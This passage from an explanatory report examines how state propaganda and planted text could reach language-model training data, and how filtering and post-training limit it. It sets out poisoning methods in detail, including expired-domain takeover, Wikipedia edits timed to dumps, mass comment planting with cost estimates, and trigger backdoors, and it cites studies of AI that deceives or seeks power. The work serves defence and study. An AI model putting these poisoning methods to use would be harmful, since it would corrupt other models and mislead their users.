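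The model also completed a press release from CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster's English-language channel, promoting a documentary about the Iraq War, timed for the American-led Summit for Democracy in March 2023. Glassbridge's sites carry paid press releases as plain HTML, so the crawler could store these even though it missed the articles. But DFRLab's illustration of the release credits PR Newswire, a commercial service that distributes announcements widely, so the model may have learned the text elsewhere. The model could also reproduce phone numbers and web addresses from announcements by firms linked to the group.

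The model reproduced nothing word for word from Reliable Russian News, the Doppelgänger site with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, but this does not show that Meta's filters removed those pages. Models usually reproduce only text that appeared many times in their training data, and they can learn a claim from articles they cannot reproduce.

The test could not cover the Pravda network because the model's knowledge cutoff is December 2023 and the operators published most of their articles later. DFRLab had few alternatives, since developers rarely release base models of this size. It described the model as roughly two generations behind the leading systems of April 2026, and cautioned that prompting a model cannot exactly reconstruct its training corpus. DFRLab's evidence that training data "has already been compromised" is text from RT and CGTN. For the Pravda network, it has shown only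 that the pages were available to developers.

### Wikipedia and other sites that a state does not own

Propaganda can also get into training data through more trusted websites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), written with the Finnish organisation CheckFirst, counted 1,907 links to 162 Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links and Ukrainian Wikipedia had 580, together 79% of the total. English Wikipedia had 133 and French Wikipedia had 28.

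Many of these links probably came from editors who needed a source for local news. Most pointed to crimea-news.com, the oldest site in the network. The Russian entries were largely biographies, chronologies and regional politics. Many of the Ukrainian entries documented Russian military losses, which a Kremlin operative would not want to publicise. DFRLab interprets bursts of new links in particular months as a sign of strategy, but it did not identify who added them.

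When a Wikipedia page links to a Pravda article, the training data collected from that page includes what the editor wrote based on the article, but not the article itself. The editor's text may matter more than the article, because developers give Wikipedia extra weight. According to DFRLab, Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion of the 499 billion tokens collected for OpenAI's GPT-3, or 0.6%, but made up 3% of the training mix. The links probably do little to guide CCBot to the Pravda sites, because Wikipedia marks its external links "nofollow", a request for crawlers to disregard them, which Common Crawl honours.

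Links from other websites can spread the Pravda network's claims and raise its sites in Common Crawl's ranking. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* identified hundreds of English-language websites that linked to Pravda pages, and more than 80% of the citations it reviewed treated the pages as credible. Even a link from an article that debunks the network can raise its rank, because harmonic centrality doesn't depend on why someone made the link. DFRLab found Pravda links in 153 Community Notes (corrections written by users of X), and most of those notes were there to debunk something. Outsiders can also get text onto a trusted site by posting in its comment section, if the text survives filtering.

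### Expired domains and timed edits

Security researchers had already shown that an outsider could tamper with some datasets by exploiting the delay between one person checking a page and another copying it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues measured two versions of this weakness in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

Makers of large image datasets often distributed only a list of web addresses with captions, and users downloaded the pictures themselves. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve different pictures from them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a well-known dataset of this kind, for $60. To see whether anyone would be affected, they bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests without serving any pictures. Over six months they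 counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have altered. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the method and found none.

After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets added cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether a file has changed. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. But the check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million pictures were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Developers who want more data therefore have a reason to leave the check off, and three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Reviewers for the conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack worked only where standard protections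 were missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked those protections.

This weakness hardly affects text from Common Crawl, which distributes the pages themselves. But text datasets had a related problem with Wikipedia, which regularly publishes complete copies of itself that developers train on. A false edit that is present when an article is copied stays in the copy, even if volunteers soon remove it from the live site. The copying followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time edits to be included. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits, without making any themselves, that an attacker could have got false edits into 6.5% of English articles this way. For other languages the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers acknowledged that bans and limits on editing would keep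 a real attacker well below these rates.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" proposes that Wikipedia protect its downloadable copies from malicious edits by copying articles in random order, or by holding each copy back for a day and including any corrections trusted moderators make in that time. Extending the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, by the paper's estimate. Staff at Wikimedia, which supports Wikipedia, acknowledged before publication that the copies were vulnerable, but the paper does not report that they changed the procedure.

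Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no moderators to correct pages and no trusted earlier version to check them against. A government that runs its own websites doesn't need these methods, because it can leave its pages up for years and wait for the crawler to return. The methods would be more useful to someone who wanted to use the reputation of a trusted source.

### News publishers that block crawlers

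Many reputable news sites now bar AI crawlers, while misinformation sites rarely do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of about 3,200 reputable news sites and 500 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. It found that 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. By May 2025, 48% of the reputable sites barred CCBot, up from 5% in September 2023, compared with 3% of the misinformation sites.

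The largest publishers block even more. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* reports that 79% of top news sites barred crawlers that collect training data and 71% barred those that fetch pages for live search. According to PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers doesn't stop citations*, about 70% of the sites in a BuzzStream study barred CCBot. FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* found that 60 of 70 large publishers restricted at least one AI crawler. Of the 70 publishers, 39 fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, but only 16 blocked its search crawler.

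Publishers block AI crawlers mainly for commercial reasons. In Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, Harry Clarkson-Bennett of the Telegraph explains that AI companies take content without paying and send few readers back. But a government that funds its own outlets loses nothing when a chatbot repeats their articles for free. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that this difference in access leads chatbots to send users to state media instead of the established Western press.

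The figures are less direct evidence of this imbalance than they seem. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied mostly English-language misinformation sites, and a state news agency is a different kind of publisher from a conspiracy blog. The only comparison between countries comes from Thunderbit, a company that sells scraping software. In its sample, 88% of German news sites and 80% of French ones blocked at least one AI crawler, but none of the Russian ones did. The sample came from the world's 10,000 most popular websites, so it probably included few Russian news sites.

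Sites can also refuse crawlers without using robots.txt. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused. Misinformation sites may therefore be less open than their robots.txt files suggest. But some crawlers may ignore the files, and the researchers did not check whether they obeyed.

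The effect on training data is probably largest for recent events and for developers with little money. Articles that Common Crawl archived before the blocks remain in its older files, so a model can still learn about the 2014 annexation of Crimea from newspapers of the time. Coverage from 2024 onwards is thinner. Large AI companies can buy some of the missing articles, and FT Strategies lists 30 commercial relationships between publishers and AI or AI-search companies. A small team that trains an open model on Common Crawl alone can still use state media but not the blocked articles.

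Common Crawl cites a 2025 conference paper which found that models lose almost no general knowledge when developers respect the blocks. This is more reassuring about facts that thousands of sites repeat, such as the boiling point of water, than about a recent disputed event, where a few newspapers may have done all the original reporting.

### What Common Crawl does about propaganda sites

Common Crawl appears to have no published rule on propaganda sites. According to the Mozilla Foundation report, it deliberately curates little so that the data can support more kinds of research. It leaves in hate speech for the same reason. Its ranking and per-domain limits keep out much low-value text, but they apply to a well-linked state broadcaster just as they do to any other well-linked site.

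Common Crawl said in November 2025 that when publishers ask it to remove their own pages, it leaves those addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. The older archive files still contain the text, because Common Crawl says it cannot edit them after publication without breaking them. Press Gazette reports that The Atlantic found material from The New York Times and Danish publishers still available after such requests. Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, denied misleading anyone and said that nobody there had called the removal work instantaneous or complete. American publishers have also sent a legal letter telling the organisation to stop scraping their sites.

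Removal from Common Crawl depends on a request from the owner, which makes the imbalance worse because newspapers ask to have their articles taken out and propagandists have no reason to. Common Crawl could leave known propaganda domains out of future crawls, but researchers would lose evidence, since DFRLab could count Pravda pages only because the archive had kept them. With a public list of flagged domains, developers could skip those sites and researchers could still study them. DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl and filtering out harmful material before training, work that currently falls to each developer.

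## What filtering removes and what passes

Before training a model, developers discard most of what a crawler collects, for reasons that have little to do with propaganda. They filter out spam, broken pages, text in the wrong language, repetition and bad writing. This also removes most copies of a mass-copied article, but an original, well-written article can pass every filter.

Two open pipelines show the process in detail. One produced Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, and the other produced FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of English text from 96 Common Crawl releases. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested the FineWeb pipeline's steps by training small models with and without them. According to *FLUX* (2026), pipelines built on Common Crawl largely share the same core design, so these two are a reasonable guide to others.

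### Extraction and simple rules

Extraction drops mastheads and menus, which are often the only differences between sister sites, so it makes copied propaganda easier to catch. Pages that load their articles with scripts, like those of the Glassbridge firms, yield almost no text, and minimum-length rules then remove them.

Blocklists of web addresses do little against propaganda. Ettinger and colleagues dropped pages whose addresses contained words from lists of spam and adult terms, which removed only 0.9% of their pages. FineWeb's list covers adult sites, and neither blocklist targets state broadcasters.

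The rules about form remove far more. Length limits removed 40% of Olmo 3's pages, limits on symbols 22% and checks for internal repetition 13%. Another rule drops any page with fewer than five sentences, which would remove the shortest Telegram posts that the Pravda network republishes. FineWeb's rules also drop pages where few lines end in punctuation or most lines are very short. An ordinary 600-word news article easily passes all of these rules.

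Both pipelines keep a page only if a language detector rates it at least 65% likely to be English. This removes the Pravda network's pages in other languages, though multilingual corpora such as FineWeb-2 would keep them. The detector doesn't measure the quality of the English, so a clumsy machine translation that calls a minister "The Column" probably passes. About 15% of Olmo 3's original documents remained after all these rules.

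### Why copying gains little

Suppose the contractor in the dam example puts the article on 150 sites, and the crawler fetches every copy. If the extracted text is identical, Olmo 3's first deduplication pass keeps only one copy. That pass removed 67% of the documents that had survived the earlier rules.

Copies with small differences need a fuzzier comparison. FineWeb's version breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences. The similarity of two documents, *s*, is the share of these sequences that they have in common. The software computes 112 short fingerprints for each document, designed so that any one of them matches with probability *s*, and sorts them into 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. The probability of this is

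1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

which comes to 56% at a similarity of 0.70, 92% at 0.80 and 98.8% at 0.85. Copies that differ only in a masthead or a closing line are therefore almost certain to match. A newly written article making the same claim shares few five-word sequences with the original, so it counts as new text.

Near-copies may be somewhat more likely than exact copies to survive Olmo 3's filtering. Ettinger and colleagues ran the fuzzy pass separately on 32 parts of the collection, so the software never compared near-copies in different parts. If they divided the documents at random, up to 32 of the 150 could remain, one in each part. The final pass, which cuts long repeated passages, would trim some of these.

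FineWeb removes fewer repeats. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all 96 releases together, which removed as much as 90% of the oldest ones, but models trained on the result were barely better than models trained on text with all its duplicates. In one release from 2013, the 10% they had kept was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. They settled on deduplicating each release separately, so a page that stays online can appear in FineWeb once for every release that includes it, though 150 copies in a single release are still reduced to one or a few.

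Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2. Deduplication across the whole collection would leave only 58 million, so each article appears about twice on average.

Copying still helps a propagandist somewhat, because it raises the chance that the crawler fetches at least one copy. It would help more if developers treated frequent duplication as a sign of quality. Ettinger and colleagues cite research which found that frequently duplicated text tends to be better, but they chose to discard this signal.

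### Quality scores and truth

Good writing helps a text more at the quality classifier than at any other filtering step. Ettinger and colleagues trained their classifier to prefer answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and three collections of chatbot instructions and conversations over ordinary web text. Chatbots wrote much of this preferred material, so the classifier may favour propaganda written by AI. 404 Media believed that AI wrote the Hanover Institute's reports.

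An article with a high quality score can also appear in the training data several times. Ettinger and colleagues set a separate repetition rate for each topic and quality tier, with a maximum of seven. In one example, they discarded the bottom 40% of documents and used the top 5% seven times. One well-written article could therefore appear seven times, while 150 copies of a poor one might all be discarded. The researchers also gave much more weight to science and software, which left less room for political articles and other subjects.

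Penedo and colleagues filtered FineWeb for educational value to make a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu. They had a Llama model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, and kept pages that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. The classifier strongly favoured a cluster of pages labelled "History, Culture, Politics", which would include much state propaganda. A slanted history of Crimea written like a school textbook might score very highly.

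Such classifiers work better against artificial text. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an off-the-shelf classifier rated all of the researchers' machine-crafted poison as low quality. However, *Dolma* (2024), the paper on the original Dolma corpus, notes that the term "quality filter" doesn't properly describe what such filtering does to a dataset.

No step in either pipeline checks whether a claim is true. Checking would mean comparing each claim in billions of documents with a reliable source, which may not exist for a data void. Even a perfect fact-checker would miss a lot of propaganda. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWARM* that propaganda often works through framing and can consist of true statements, value judgements or untestable claims.

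State media passes these filters in large amounts. Li and colleagues matched FineWeb's pages against 1,183 web addresses of state and public media. Russian outlets accounted for 8.26 million English pages, second only to American ones with 15.7 million. But state and public media together made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The addresses belong to known outlets, so the figures don't cover disguised ones.

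In the same data, the share of English state-media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the increase came after mid-2024, when pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold and those from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute this to independent publishers blocking crawlers. Part of the increase is because they applied 2025 labels to every year, but with 2022 labels the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

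### An estimate for planted comments

Graf and colleagues measured how often text that an outsider posts in a website's comment section would reach a training corpus. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities: that a page accepts comments, that a planted comment survives crawling and extraction, and that the page containing it survives filtering. They worked with saved copies of pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and posted nothing on real websites. They replaced real comments in the copies with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through Olmo 3's tools.

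They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. Extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that still contained one, 28.8% survived the simple rules, 40.4% of those survived the English filter, and 47.1% of the remainder survived the quality classifier, which makes 5.5% for filtering as a whole. The overall probability is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

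Pages with planted comments survived filtering only slightly less often than pages with their original comments (5.5% versus 7.2%). Graf and colleagues also had an AI model repeatedly revise comments using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. The filters evaluate whole pages, so the page that hosts a comment probably matters more for survival than the comment's wording.

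Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to install a backdoor. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, getting that many into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.0013). Each attempt tries a page picked at random from the crawl, and most pages have no comment section, so only about 6,500 comments would actually be posted. Graf and colleagues consider this volume achievable with automated commenting.

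That may be optimistic for an attacker. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment features, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. If an attacker could use only these pages, the overall probability would fall to about 0.03% and the number of attempts would rise above 800,000. Graf and colleagues also acknowledge that websites may have bot protections that don't show in a saved page.

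Planted comments could in principle affect more documents than Wikipedia contains. Wikipedia makes up 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents available for Dolma 3, or 0.067%. But to match that share, someone would have to comment on about half of all the pages in Common Crawl that accept comments. In this comparison, a long page with one planted comment of about 38 words also counts the same as an entire encyclopedia article.

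Advertisements, by contrast, don't work as a route into training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on archived pages and found no text adverts. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders that a browser would fill later. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, but most of the adverts appeared in separate frames whose contents the host page can't read. None of the advertising text left on the pages came from an advertiser.

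### What survives rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Ettinger and colleagues used a related technique in a later stage of training, where synthetic questions and answers based on Reddit posts made up 5.9% of the text.

Graf and colleagues tested how well planted text survives rewriting by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. Strings of random characters survived in only 1.2%, and the trigger phrase for one type of backdoor in 6.7%. Rewriting is a much better defence against backdoors than against propaganda, since a good paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning. It might even make propaganda more persuasive by giving it the tone of an encyclopedia.

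### Why the estimate doesn't apply to propaganda sites

A state that owns a website doesn't depend on anyone's comment section, so the 3.4% doesn't apply. Extraction software is designed to keep a page's main article, so it probably keeps articles more often than comments. The 5.5% for filtering depends heavily on the pages that hosted the comments, many of which failed the English filter. An English news article written to a normal standard should pass more often.

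Other differences make a propaganda site's text less likely to reach the training data. Graf and colleagues started with pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, while a new site that few pages link to may wait a long time to be crawled. Deduplication made no difference to the comments, presumably because each was on a different page, but it removes most copies of a syndicated article. A developer can also block an entire propaganda domain, but can hardly block every website with a comment section. Researchers could estimate how often propaganda pages pass the same filters by running archived copies through them, but no such estimate appears to be public.

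### Filters built to stop propaganda

Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, has filtered its training data specifically for Russian state propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting model, which has 30 billion weights and covers 34 European languages.

They began by removing whole domains in every language. Their blacklists include outlets under EU sanctions, sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted, and the Pravda network. They consider complying with these restrictions a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice.

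The remaining Russian text still contained a lot of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so Bergmanis and colleagues sorted the documents into 200 topics, using software that finds words that tend to occur together. They then removed the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of their Russian documents.

They applied this second filter only to Russian because most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can lead to up to 15 years in prison and the law also suppresses favourable writing about LGBT people. Russian text on these subjects is therefore likely to be one-sided, even when no propagandist wrote it.

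This is a good argument about the average document, but the filter removes documents by topic, regardless of viewpoint. An exiled journalist's account of the war shares many words with a Kremlin outlet's, so the filter probably removes both. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums. A user who asks the model in Russian about the war would then get an answer based largely on what the model learned in other languages, which may be what its developers want.

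Nobody knows how well the filtering worked, because training a second model without it for comparison would have been too expensive. Bergmanis and colleagues ran no formal tests for political bias, partly because suitable tests don't exist for most of the model's languages. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda.

Filtering matters more in small languages because developers often repeat scarce text. TildeOpen's corpus has 9.8 billion unique tokens of Latvian, compared with 397 billion of English, and the model was trained on the Latvian text 2.35 times on average. A planted Latvian article that got past the filters would make up a larger share of the text in its language than an English article of the same length, and it would also be repeated in training.

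### Other proposed defences

Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software could separate comments from the main text, then remove them or filter them more strictly. This would address the weakness they measured, but would do nothing about a state's own websites. It could also remove useful material, since the Reddit explanations that Olmo 3's classifier prefers are also posts by members of the public.

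Developers could also consider a page's origin. Graf and colleagues propose flagging pages that let anyone post without an account, or giving them less weight in training. The same idea would work for state outlets. A developer might keep an article from RT but never repeat it in training, however well it scored for quality. The model would still learn what the Russian government says, which it needs to answer questions about Russian policy.

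Another proposal is to compare copies of the same page from successive crawls and treat newly added user text as riskier. This might catch a burst of planted comments or a hostile edit made just before a crawl. But it would also flag the innocent comments people add all the time, and it would miss an article that a state published on its own site before the first crawl.

Developers could also label the source of each document during training, for example by putting the outlet's name and owner at the top. Ideally, the model would then learn "RT reports that engineers hid a crack in the dam" instead of learning that they hid it. Li and colleagues have released labels with seven levels of government control, which could serve this purpose for known state outlets. But users' questions don't come with source labels, so the model might still repeat the claim as its own. A copy of a state outlet's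 article on an unlisted site would also have a misleadingly neutral label.

Website owners can also help by requiring accounts, limiting how quickly people can post and moderating comments. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues examined, so changing its default settings could have a large effect.

### The costs of filtering

Removing state media would discard little of the English text but much more of the text in some other languages. State media supplies 17.8% of all Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 7.0% of Serbian pages in Latin script. Li and colleagues classify 58.5% of the Uyghur state-media pages as government-controlled, so removing only those would still eliminate about a tenth of the available Uyghur text. A filter that removed all state media would also needlessly discard 6.8% of Māori pages, all of which come from independent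 public broadcasters.

Domain lists miss propaganda on unlisted sites. Tonneau and colleagues collected 2,183 search results in nine languages from January 2024, and trained coders judged that 18% of the pages supported a particular Kremlin narrative. A blocklist combining four public lists missed most of these pages because many were on mainstream sites. *Beyond the pale* (2026) reports a similar problem with extremist text in Dolma. Most of the extremist sources supplied only one document each to the sample, and more of the text came from comments on scattered message boards and information sites.

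Developers usually apply blocklists before deduplication, as in Olmo 3 and FineWeb, which makes copies on unlisted sites harder to catch. If a developer blocklisted RT, the software would remove RT's copy of an article first, and a copy on an unlisted site would then look original. A developer could instead find the duplicates first and flag every copy of an article that also appears on a listed site. But state outlets also republish news agency reports, so this would wrongly flag some legitimate journalism.

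Filtering pages by their text works better than filtering by domain, but it still makes many mistakes. The best language model that Tonneau and colleagues tested reached an F1 score of 0.73. This score combines the share of flagged pages that support a narrative with the share of supporting pages that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. Classifiers trained for the task reached about 0.5. The smaller language models tended to mistake discussion of a narrative for support, so a filter based on them could remove fact-checks along with propaganda. The better models would be expensive to run on billions of documents. Even the small classifier behind FineWeb-Edu needed 6,000 hours of processor time on high-end AI chips.

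People also disagree about what counts as propaganda. Agreement between the coders was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They rarely disagreed about whether a page supported the claim that Ukraine's army has a Nazi ideology, but they disagreed on about a quarter of pages when the claim was that Russia's economy could prosper under sanctions. A filter would have to classify pages like these, which may be repeating propaganda or making a defensible economic argument.

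Lists of outlets involve political judgements as well. Li and colleagues used a database that in 2025 reclassified the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to government-controlled. As a result, 58% of the English-language American pages in their collection counted as controlled, when every American page would previously have counted as independent. A developer who automatically removed controlled outlets would have deleted years of Voice of America articles because of the reclassification.

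Governments could use the same tools to remove criticism of themselves. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment research can help censors, argues that keyword and domain filters can remove particular facts or historical events from a model's training data, while classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. It adds that someone who filters a public dataset can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. TildeOpen's makers, for example, took much of their text from FineWeb-2 and other public collections, so filtering choices made there could easily carry over to their model. Publishing the list of removed domains and topics would at least let others challenge it.

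### What commercial developers disclose

Commercial developers publish much less about their filtering. Penedo and colleagues describe curation methods as often "closely guarded trade secrets", and note that Meta released the weights of Llama 3 but not its training data. Outsiders do know that Meta and Microsoft used classifiers for educational content to filter the training data for Llama 3 and Phi-3.

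*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a collection of 245 billion raw pages from commercial suppliers and a selected part of Common Crawl. Its developers sorted the pages by subject, removed near-duplicates within each subject and applied rules about form. They then used quality classifiers for general English, science and code, but not for mathematics. Copying an article many times would therefore probably gain little, but the report does not show whether a particular state outlet's articles are in the corpus.

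Bergmanis and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had previously taken an approach like theirs to propaganda when training a language model. They could only know about public work, so a commercial lab may already be blocking the Pravda network without announcing it.

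## How much text it takes to change a model's usual answers

Some planted text will get past a developer's filters. Researchers test how much it takes to change a model's answers by adding a known amount of slanted text to a training corpus, training a model on it, and comparing the result with a model trained without the slanted text. They usually give the amount as a poison rate, the share of training tokens that comes from planted text. Full training runs are expensive, so the models in these experiments are small by commercial standards. The planted text is also simpler than real propaganda, and much of it concerns brands and trivia.

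### The first full test

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to follow planted text from pretraining to a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens from the original Dolma corpus. In most runs, they planted 0.1% of the tokens. They then post-trained the models, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

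The researchers tried four attacks. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger phrase was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the text of its prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth, which they called belief manipulation, was a default shift and needed no trigger. It used 50 comparisons between products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons in which the planted answer was always wrong, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest. Each comparison had 50 questions. The researchers put 40 into the training text, with answers favouring the chosen side, and kept 10 for testing. The attack succeeded on a test question if the model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the chosen side than to the opposite answer.

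After post-training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that California is larger than Texas. The backdoors that made models produce gibberish or repeat their prompts also survived, but the one for harmful requests did not.

Zhang and colleagues showed that belief manipulation had an effect when they poisoned 0.1% of the training data. That is a hundred times the 0.001% that people often quote from this paper as being enough. The lower figure applies only to the gibberish backdoor, the one attack they tested at lower rates.

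The planted text also had advantages that a propagandist's articles would lack. It consisted of conversations between a user and an assistant, so it closely resembled the test. If the researchers divided the 100 million planted tokens evenly, each comparison got about a million. Those all came from 40 short questions and answers, so each exchange must have appeared hundreds of times. If someone published those copies as separate web pages, deduplication would remove most of them.

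Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of a model's training data. They started from an earlier estimate that well-timed edits could get into 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the training data for the first OLMo models, so they calculated that up to 0.27% of the corpus could be poisoned. But 6.5% is more than a real attacker could manage, and Wikipedia is a much smaller part of the newer Dolma 3. The same edits would affect about 0.004% of its documents, scattered across every subject in the encyclopedia.

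### What remains after post-training

In 2026 Graf and colleagues tested whether lower rates of planted text could change a model's usual answers. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on about 40 tokens of Dolma 3 web text per weight, or about 52 billion tokens for the largest. In each run, the planted text favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of companies, the researchers wrote 60 short questions with answers, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing.

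Before post-training, the clean 1.3-billion-weight model preferred the chosen company 52.5% of the time. A poison rate of 0.001% raised this to 63.7%, 0.01% raised it to 71.2%, and 0.1% raised it to 71.5%. The tenfold increase in planted text from 0.01% to 0.1% made almost no difference, so the effect seems to level off.

The shift fell from 11–19 percentage points to 2–3 after the researchers trained the models on ordinary chat and safety conversations. The three poisoned models then scored between 53.6% and 54.6%, compared with 51.3% for the clean one. The remaining shift is uncertain because the test had only 60 questions across the three pairs of companies, and the clean models' scores differed by about five points between model sizes.

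The format of the planted text also affected whether its influence survived post-training. Some versions labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", some used "Q" and "A", and some had no labels. All three had about the same effect before post-training. Afterwards, at a poison rate of 0.1%, the labelled versions still shifted the largest model by 2 to 3 points, but the unlabelled version no longer had an effect (−0.3 points). News articles don't carry such labels, so they are probably closest to the version whose effect disappeared.

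The two experiments had different results for larger models. Graf and colleagues found that the share of the shift that survived fell as models grew, while Zhang and colleagues found lasting shifts in models up to 7 billion weights and no clear pattern by size. The amount of planted text doesn't explain the difference, since Graf and colleagues, at their highest rate, gave their largest model far more text per comparison. Different post-training data might explain it, but nobody has tested that. Both experiments also used much simpler post-training than commercial developers do, whose recipes include long stages of reinforcement learning.

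### Whether only retraining can remove a planted claim

DFRLab's view that only a full retrain can remove planted content looks too strong for shifts in a model's usual answers. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, ordinary post-training removed about four-fifths or more of the measured shift, although none of the training conversations were meant to correct it. Some trace may remain undetected, such as a bias that appears only in longer answers, but a developer doesn't need to remove every trace for users to get normal answers.

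Other experiments show that training can implant false claims very firmly in a model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) further trained a finished assistant, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on 40,000 AI-written documents that presented one false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They repeated this for 24 claims, from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law.

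The researchers then tested whether the model had absorbed the claim or was only repeating it. After training the model on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), they asked it to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. For most claims, the false information carried over into related tasks. It also persisted through a four-turn debate with another AI model that pointed out contradictions. Telling the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles reduced the effect only slightly. Giving a reasoning model more time to think did not reliably reduce it.

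Training worked much better when the false claim was plausible. Claims that contradicted basic science were fragile, and the model could sometimes identify them as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text. The probability that the model assigned to the false answer before training was a fairly good predictor of how well the training would work. A state would therefore probably find it easier to plant a claim about an obscure official than a claim that a famous war never happened.

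The effect typically appeared with a modest amount of text, between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (about 1 to 5 million tokens), though implausible claims required more. Larger models learned the claims at least as well as smaller ones.

But these results don't apply directly to seeding. Half of the documents in the extra training supported a single claim, and no later training followed that could weaken the effect. Text on a public website would be a tiny part of pretraining, and post-training would still follow. Slocum and colleagues show how firmly a false claim can be trained into a model under ideal conditions, which someone outside the company cannot create.

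Their method is another reason to doubt that retraining is the only remedy. It replaced true information in a finished model with false information, so a developer could presumably use it to replace a planted falsehood with the truth. Writing the 40,000 documents cost about $80 per claim, far less than a new pretraining run. But the developer would need to know which claim to correct, and nobody has tested this kind of correction on claims that a model picked up during pretraining.

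*Believe It or Not* found that a model, when challenged, dropped claims from its prompt much more readily than claims from its training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found the same even after researchers had trained a model to accept facts from its prompt. Live search also adds text to the prompt, so users may have more success challenging a false claim from a search result than one from training.

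### Text about AI that outlasts post-training

The strongest evidence that pretraining text can affect a finished assistant comes from safety research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether text about AI in the training data affects how a model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of mostly web text. For some models, about 1% of the tokens came from added stories, articles and textbook passages about AI systems in difficult situations. In one set of these documents the AI behaved as its developers would want, and in the other it deceived people or sought power.

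The test gave the models thousands of scenarios that offered a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one. Before post-training, the model with no added text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding the documents about well-behaved AI reduced this to 9%. The model trained on those documents did almost as well on scenarios from sources that the researchers had not used when writing them, so it had done more than memorize answers.

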